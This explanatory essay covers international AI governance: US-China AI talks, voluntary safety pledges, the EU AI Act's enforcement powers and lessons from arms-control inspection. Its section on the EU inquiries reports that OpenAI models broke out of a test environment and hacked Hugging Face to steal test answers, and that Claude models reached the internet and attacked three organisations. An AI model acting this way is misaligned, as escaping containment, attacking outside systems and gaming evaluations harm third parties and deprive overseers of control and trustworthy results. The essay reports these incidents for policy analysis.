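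Governments disagreed over international rules for AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Pakistan, which belongs to a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

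### Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026

American officials were more flexible in private. Trump and Xi discussed shared safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but it was the first only for Trump's administration, since officials from both countries had held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

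Xi then went to Washington. On the morning of their summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

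Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But the caller decides what to disclose. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on detail, and mentions neither a duty to notify nor a definition of an incident.

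Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

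The broader rule would prohibit a drone from picking its own target, while the narrower one might allow it if a general had ordered the operation. A reader would ordinarily check the text to see which rule was agreed, but Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. By contrast, both sides had put the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

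The table sets out the main promises to date.

| Promise | Who made it | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies, mostly American | No | Nobody with a formal role; researchers use what companies publish | Bad publicity; possibly a consumer protection case if a company misled people |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
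| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | No | The company, and any outsiders it involves | Nothing specified; bad publicity |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Biden and Xi | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | About 60 countries, then more than 80 | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Council of Europe convention, opened 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes once in force, but with exemptions for national security and defence | National oversight bodies; states report to a conference of the parties | Remedies under national law; negotiation between states |
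| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | No known legal duty | Each side relies on what the other reports | Nothing announced |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | No published text | Nobody | Nothing announced |

### Scoring the White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises is a 2025 paper by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the sixteen companies on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

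OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A careful company also has more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject, because a full description of its defences would help a thief. Some signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, don't mainly develop frontier models, so the average is a poor guide to the leading labs. I would put more weight on the range than on any single score. Companies that had signed the same eight commitments gave the public very different amounts of evidence that they were following them.

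The results are also relevant to the Seoul commitments. Their list of "current best practices" repeats the eight White House promises almost item for item, including the one about model weights, and nine of the sixteen companies in the study were original Seoul signatories.

Companies sometimes disclose things that embarrass them. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic reported four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. This counts in favour of voluntary reporting, but outsiders cannot learn from it how many cases any company has missed or kept to itself.

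### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It published a short report in mid-April and a longer one at the end of the month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to publish safety reports by fixed deadlines, to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when, and to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

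Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including this one, went through rigorous checks, some by outside testers. It had earlier explained the missing report by calling the March release experimental.

Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, but they did not define deployment or set a deadline for the reports. A company could finish testing a model in February, release it in March and publish the report in April, and still keep both promises as written.

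The parliamentarians' account of what the promise was for is more convincing. A safety report published after millions of people have started using a model cannot inform the decision whether to release it, and calling a public release experimental does not change who can use the model. But no court or regulator is responsible for interpreting the Seoul commitments, so the dispute ended without a finding.

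### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first company safety plan of the kind that the Seoul summit commitments later called for. Its central promise was to stop training or releasing more capable models if the company's safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

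Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said the science was less clear than expected, so tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not introduced the rules that the company had hoped its example would encourage. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

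Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, with outside review of the reports in some circumstances. It would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company out of five may do little for safety if the other four keep going. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, and the promise was worth having because it would apply when stopping was expensive. People who had relied on it found that the company could remove it by publishing a new document.

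Anthropic announced and explained the change, so it isn't the same as cheating, and this is roughly the procedure the Seoul commitments set out for a company whose approach evolves. It is doubtful that the procedure was meant to cover removing a promise to stop, since the Seoul text has a separate clause against developing a model whose risks nobody can control, and that clause makes no exception for competition.

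Seven months later Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each new technology it released was safe. This commitment covers releases but not what the company trains and uses internally, and Anthropic still decides what counts as safe. His request to governments in the same speech fits the February reasoning better, because a company that will not stop alone might stop with its rivals if it could tell that they had stopped too.

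## Whether AI commitments share the weakness

A company can keep its AI safety pledge while its government does what the company promised not to do. Suppose an American developer finds that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Unable to make the model safe, the developer shelves it, as promised at Seoul. The pledge doesn't stop a government agency from training a similar model in its own data centre, or Congress from ordering the developer to hand over the shelved one.

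Presidents can easily withdraw their own or their predecessors' promises, as Biden did when he revoked most of Obama's Directive 28. If Trump did agree with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions, he or a later president can abandon that agreement without asking Congress.

Security exemptions are at least as wide in AI commitments as they were in the data arrangements. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act both exclude national defence. The Act's clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a system that a company sells to both the public and an army is still covered for its civilian uses. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces the clause to the final stages of the negotiations and warns that national security is hard to separate from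 public security in practice.

Outsiders also have less recourse than the travel company's customer in Dublin, who could sue one of the two firms. Someone harmed by an AI model may be able to sue for negligence, but not for a breach of the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul commitments.

*The Future of the EU-US Privacy Shield* (Fahey and Terpan, 2023) judges such arrangements by how binding the text is and how strictly it is enforced. Privacy Shield was weak on both. Its only binding document was the Commission's own decision, which relied on letters from the US that contained no real legal guarantees. The joint reviews of 2017, 2018 and 2019 let the Commission examine the arrangement directly, but it could only recommend changes. Most of the AI promises made since 2023 are weaker still, because they have no binding document, no joint review and no regulator assigned to enforce them.

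This is a strong argument against relying on the current AI pledges, but it is weaker evidence of what a better agreement could achieve, because the data arrangements differed from AI agreements in several ways.

### What a treaty would fix

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for agreements between states. Article 26 requires a state to carry out its treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars it from using its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary international law.

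Article 27 addresses the problem of the wrong party making the promise. The California firm had to break its contract because American law overrode it. If the United States had promised by treaty not to demand the data, it could not have justified the demand to other governments by citing an act of Congress. Privacy Shield offered no such protection because, as Fahey and Terpan note, the EU did not conclude it under its treaty-making procedure.

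A treaty can bind a state under international law without binding everyone inside it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had breached a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor his instruction was binding domestic law, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín. An AI treaty would need domestic legislation to bind labs and defence departments too.

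States can also leave treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly regulate how one state may withdraw and don't define when the whole agreement should end. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, if the parties intended to allow it, or if the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Under strict conditions, a state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw. Finke thinks this could apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause, citing less careful competitors.

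Finke suggests requiring members to give four months' public notice before leaving an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken roughly that long, so the members would have some time to respond to a newcomer. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, but it is still longer than the notice a president has to give before revoking an executive order.

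None of this makes a breach easier to detect. If a government secretly trains a forbidden model, it violates a treaty rather than a pledge, but its treaty partners may be just as unaware of the violation as they would be under a pledge.

### The EU could cut off the data

The EU had power over Washington because it controlled the data. The exporters were in Europe and needed a legal basis for each transfer. Brookings argues that this gave the EU's court more leverage over American intelligence practices than over those of the EU's own members. Some 5,300 companies were using Privacy Shield when the court struck it down in 2020, and Fahey and Terpan estimate that commerce dependent on transatlantic data flows is worth €900 billion a year. The threat to that commerce led the United States to offer limits on surveillance and a review court that it had not offered in 2016.

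A foreign AI project doesn't depend on Europe's permission in the same way. A laboratory in Nevada or Inner Mongolia can train a model with its own engineers, data and electricity. It needs advanced chips, which few companies can make, so the countries that control the supply have some leverage. That leverage is greatest before delivery, because installed chips keep working. Access to European customers also provides leverage over companies that want to sell there, but it matters very little to a military laboratory.

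Some researchers have proposed building a cut-off into AI hardware, with each signatory holding a key that the others' data centres need to run. Finke hopes for something like this but assumes it won't exist, in which case a great power's main reason to comply would be to avoid damaging its reputation. How much that damage would hurt is uncertain, and depends partly on whether countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries that lack it.

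### A court that could read the rules

The judges who annulled Privacy Shield could compare an American statute with the rights standard in the EU Charter, and they had authority over the Commission decision that linked the two. According to Brookings, they also had hundreds of pages of expert testimony and American submissions so detailed that Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, called them "remarkable". The judges treated the published statute as the definitive account of the law and gave little weight to executive rules, which the court's legal adviser had dismissed as "internal administrative directives".

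No court reviews AI agreements in this way. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no text for a judge to review.

AI commitments can't fail in the way Privacy Shield did, because a court can only annul something that has legal effect. Fahey and Terpan argue that Privacy Shield's softness led inevitably to its annulment, but Schrems could challenge it because companies needed it to make their transfers lawful. Developers don't need the Bletchley Declaration to train a model lawfully, so a weak AI declaration can stay in place for decades without anyone having to defend it.

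### What the data cases say about inspection

The commercial side of Safe Harbor offers better evidence that AI agreements need inspectors than the court judgment on Privacy Shield does, because for years nobody counted the false claims of Safe Harbor membership. The Privacy Shield judgment is poor evidence because American law openly permitted the surveillance the court objected to.

An AI agreement could have the same problem as Privacy Shield even if inspections were perfect. Finke points out that limiting the computing power used to train a model would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still make models more capable. Inspectors could confirm every year that every country was below the limit while models became more dangerous. Inspection helps only if governments have chosen a rule that would keep people safe when everyone obeys it.

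### When an unverified promise is enough

Take a government that cares only about its own costs and benefits. It will keep a promise if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating:

*probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating*

If cheating is worth 10 to the government, in arbitrary units, and it would lose 40 if punished, the chance of detection must be above 25% to deter it, because a quarter of 40 is 10. Deterrence depends on the government's own estimate of each quantity, so a bluff about satellites can work, and even an excellent satellite has no deterrent effect if the government doesn't know it exists.

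The threshold changes with the details:

- If detection also takes away whatever the cheater gained, the threshold falls to 20%. At that level the cheater has an 80% chance of keeping 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, which cancel out.
- If inspectors wrongly accuse honest governments 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 35%, because honesty no longer guarantees safety from punishment.
- A secret project that takes three years, with a separate 10% chance of discovery each year, has about a 27% chance of discovery overall. Modest monitoring may be enough if it continues for long enough.
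- If the gain is 50 and the penalty 40, even certain detection will not deter the government.

The most worrying case for AI is the one where the gain from breaking a commitment exceeds the penalty. A government may believe that the first country to build a vastly more capable system will be too powerful to punish. It would then expect a very large gain and almost no penalty, and better monitoring alone would not change its decision. Monitoring could still help if it gave other countries enough warning to act before the project succeeded.

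At the other extreme, a government gains nothing from cheating, or even loses by it, so its promise needs no verification. Neither Washington nor Beijing benefits if one of its own models escapes from a test and attacks its banks, or if terrorists use AI to make a pathogen. Promises to prevent such things are believable because each government would want to prevent them anyway. Writing the promises down is still useful because officials on both sides then know whom to call and what the other side considers dangerous.

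Reputation and norms help soft promises work in more situations. A company that breaks a public pledge may lose customers or staff, which adds to the penalty. Engineers who take the pledge seriously may refuse to help break it, or may report the breach, which makes cheating harder to carry out and to hide. These effects are weaker inside a secret military programme, where the staff have promised not to talk and the public can't see their work.

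Supporters of soft commitments also argue that they make stronger ones easier to reach later. The history of data agreements partly supports this, since each arrangement did more to restrain surveillance than the one before. But two court defeats drove those improvements, and Safe Harbor stayed in force for fifteen years before the first. The AI summits have had no comparable pressure, and their texts have contained less about safety over time. I don't think this makes the early declarations worthless, but it does mean we shouldn't expect them to become rules on their own.

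### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, legally binds companies that offer AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that its AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

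The AI Office can demand documents and examine the model itself. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows an evaluation when a company's information is insufficient or when the office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the company can't easily adjust the model's behaviour to suit the test.

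Privacy Shield's annual review never provided this kind of verification. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access to its model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can also keep a dangerous model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that it cannot, and that its powers ultimately amount to fines. He is partly right, because under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine. But the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken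 the Act. That regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A company might argue in court that a procedural regulation cannot create such a large power. Scannell's other point, that an order to withdraw a model does little if anyone can still download it, is harder to rebut.

Article 101 of the European Commission's text allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If holding back a model for a few months would cost it €3 billion in sales, it would lose less by releasing the model and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The threat of losing European customers is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

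If a developer offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a serious risk, the Act also lets the Commission make that commitment binding by decision. The Seoul commitments had no such mechanism.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon had a case it could use its powers on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the models did it to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations.

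Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so the Commission may have known more than Parliament did. Either way, the information came from the company. The AI Office's confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI developers could give it another source.

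In August the European Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies around the world. In early September, MLex reported another hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, this time against a German website. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintained that day that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

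OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. By early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

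### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real systems, although neither company had planned a real-world test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The Commission suggested that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and said it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member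 of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) supports part of the Commission's argument. It reads the Act as applying to AI systems that a company uses internally, exempting only those developed and used purely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would probably cover a company whose engineers use an unreleased model to write commercial software, though a company that was only testing the model would have a better defence.

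Establishing whether the models had been released may also settle some of the dispute. MLex describes the OpenAI models as unreleased, but The Next Web reports that they included Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, an exemption for testing before release fits poorly.

The Commission has the better argument about the Act's purpose. A model can do serious harm before anyone sells it, as Hugging Face learned, and a risk assessment is useful only if the developer does it before release. But judges may give more weight to the Act's wording, which protects testing in broad terms. If they do, the Act will have a gap at the stage when developers know least about what a new model can do.

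### What the AI Office can handle

The office is small for the work it has to do. In July, its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all AI safety staff in the office. Before August, the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Access is now compulsory, but the small unit still has to decide what to request and make sense of what it receives.

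The US government could also forbid an American developer to send a model's weights abroad, and the developer would then face a fine in Europe for obeying American law. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, though the Trump administration abandoned them that May. The AI Office also has no right to inspect a model that a government, in Europe or elsewhere, trains purely for its own military.

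## What arms control shows about inspection, 1972 to 2026

Governments have long had to check on each other's militaries, most directly under treaties on weapons that a rival could hide. Some of those treaties let each side inspect the other, while others left each side to gather what information it could without inspections.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspectors or require countries to declare their laboratories. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

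The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian medicines, did much of the work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

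Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied any violation. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories too, but the visitors never got into them. Finke notes that in 2025 the United States was still accusing Russia of violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

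From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. The administration argued that inspectors would probably miss violations, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and that visits would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. European governments thought even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both sides had a point, because visits to declared laboratories would have made those sites harder to misuse but might never have led anyone to a secret one.

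### Counting missiles

The lack of inspectors does not by itself explain the failure. Also in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers and missile defences, again without on-site inspection. They relied on national technical means, a state's own methods of observing others without needing permission, such as satellites. A missile silo is much easier to see from space than a vat of anthrax. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, before satellites could count the launchers.

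Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it relied heavily on inspectors. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reports that they checked every declared facility in the first 90 days, 31 American and 133 Soviet. The two countries then destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles by May 1991. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants.

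Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The treaty allowed each side at most 185 short-notice inspections in that time, so most of the American inspections were of other kinds, such as checks of the opening declarations.

START, the treaty on long-range weapons that took effect in 1994, used similar methods until it expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each country declared its totals twice a year, notified the other when it moved a weapon or changed its status, and could carry out 18 inspections a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by 2020. Both sides used their full inspection quota in each of the first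 nine years, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Up to ten of the yearly inspections went to bases with deployed missiles. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten at every base carried more warheads than declared, a single inspection would have a 10% chance of finding one, and ten inspections would have about a 65% chance. The host would face the same risk again the following year.

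Inspection's contribution to the reductions is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records that Russia already had only 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty took effect. Critics argued that Russia would have retired its old missiles anyway. The count rose to 1,796 in September 2016, and some analysts suspected that Russia planned to abandon the treaty. It fell to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline. Even if the treaty did not cause the reduction, it let the United States check the numbers as they changed.

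### Violations that continued after detection

The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, though the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that satellite monitoring continued. By 2013 the United States was telling Russia that a new cruise missile violated the treaty. Russia denied this and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American intelligence had found what it considered a violation without the help of inspectors, but years of complaints did not end it.

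New START broke down more openly. The United States and Russia halted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to accept an American inspection, according to the US State Department (2023). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

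The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with "high confidence" that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but says it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. Without inspectors, the United States could use satellites and other national means to rule out a large build-up, but could not get an exact count. The report acknowledges that inspections would have left some uncertainty too.

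In an encouraging case from 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union defended the radar for years, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington, which gave his government a reason to act on the evidence.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, though without verification, and that the United States had not formally replied. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. On 17 February a senior American official said he knew of no such understanding between the two countries, according to RFE/RL's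 *New START*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes it as implausible that either country will admit the other's inspectors soon, and suggests cooperative monitoring by satellite instead.

### What Iraq hid from nuclear inspectors

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly inspected Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Iraq had declared its reactor fuel there, and the inspectors confirmed that none was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a nuclear weapon in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had never declared.

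The inspectors had done what their agreement required. They could check whether a declaration was correct but had little power to find out whether it was complete. On routine inspections, they could visit only the agreed points where Iraq kept declared material. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden programme and had little information about where to look.

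After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq still concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. He revealed things that outsiders had failed to find, as an insider had done with Biopreparat.

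In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider powers. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared nuclear material. They can also compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records and published research. But they cannot search a country at will, and a government can decline to sign.

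North Korea showed the limits of better detection. In 1992 IAEA samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, seems to solve the problem of undeclared sites. It provides for routine inspections of declared sites, and it also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country. The accused government has no right to refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote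 to do so within 12 hours.

In the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member has requested a challenge inspection of another, despite repeated accusations of cheating. In September 2017 Russia finished destroying the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, and international inspectors confirmed this. Six months later somebody used a Soviet-developed nerve agent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the convention's inspectors to identify the poison but did not demand a search of a Russian laboratory.

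Governments seldom explain why they have not accused someone, so the reasons are partly guesswork. An accuser may have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message to choose the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the hosts used the delay to clean up, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim innocence. The accused may also demand a search of the accuser's laboratories. Quiet diplomacy or a fact-finding mission, such as those sent to Syria, carries less risk.

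### Inspection that reassures and inspection that exposes

Coe and Vaynman think a conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the inspecting country attack or build better weapons. If no level of access satisfies both governments, they will not reach a deal.

The argument rests on a model of a country tempted to arm in secret. In each period its attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability τ. Once the other side learns of the cheating, either way, the cheater loses the rewards of the deal, S. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the deal deters cheating if:

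*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here G is the value of successfully arming compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose the attempt has a 20% chance of success and costs 2, the weapons are worth 100, and the rewards are worth 40. The right side is then 18 and the left side is 8 + 32τ, so monitors must detect at least 31% of failed attempts. Suppose also that any inspections that detect more than 25% would reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack than keep the deal. Then no level of inspection would work, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

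If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. This result is more hopeful than that of a calculation with a fixed penalty, because the other side can offer larger rewards out of what it saves by avoiding an arms race. The result depends on arming taking long enough for the other side to respond. That assumption would fail if one secret training run could give a country a decisive lead.

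The historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because ships took years to build in plain sight. They did not agree to limit air or land forces. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The INF talks first stalled over an American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Americans later realised they did not want Soviet inspectors moving freely around American factories. The final treaty allowed narrower access. At the monitored Soviet missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

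Iraq in the 1990s is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the conflict between transparency and security. That is hard to establish, but the case shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating.

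Governments can also use security as an excuse to refuse inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military was resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A negotiator who hears that a site is too secret to inspect cannot easily tell whether the government is protecting military secrets or hiding its own failures.

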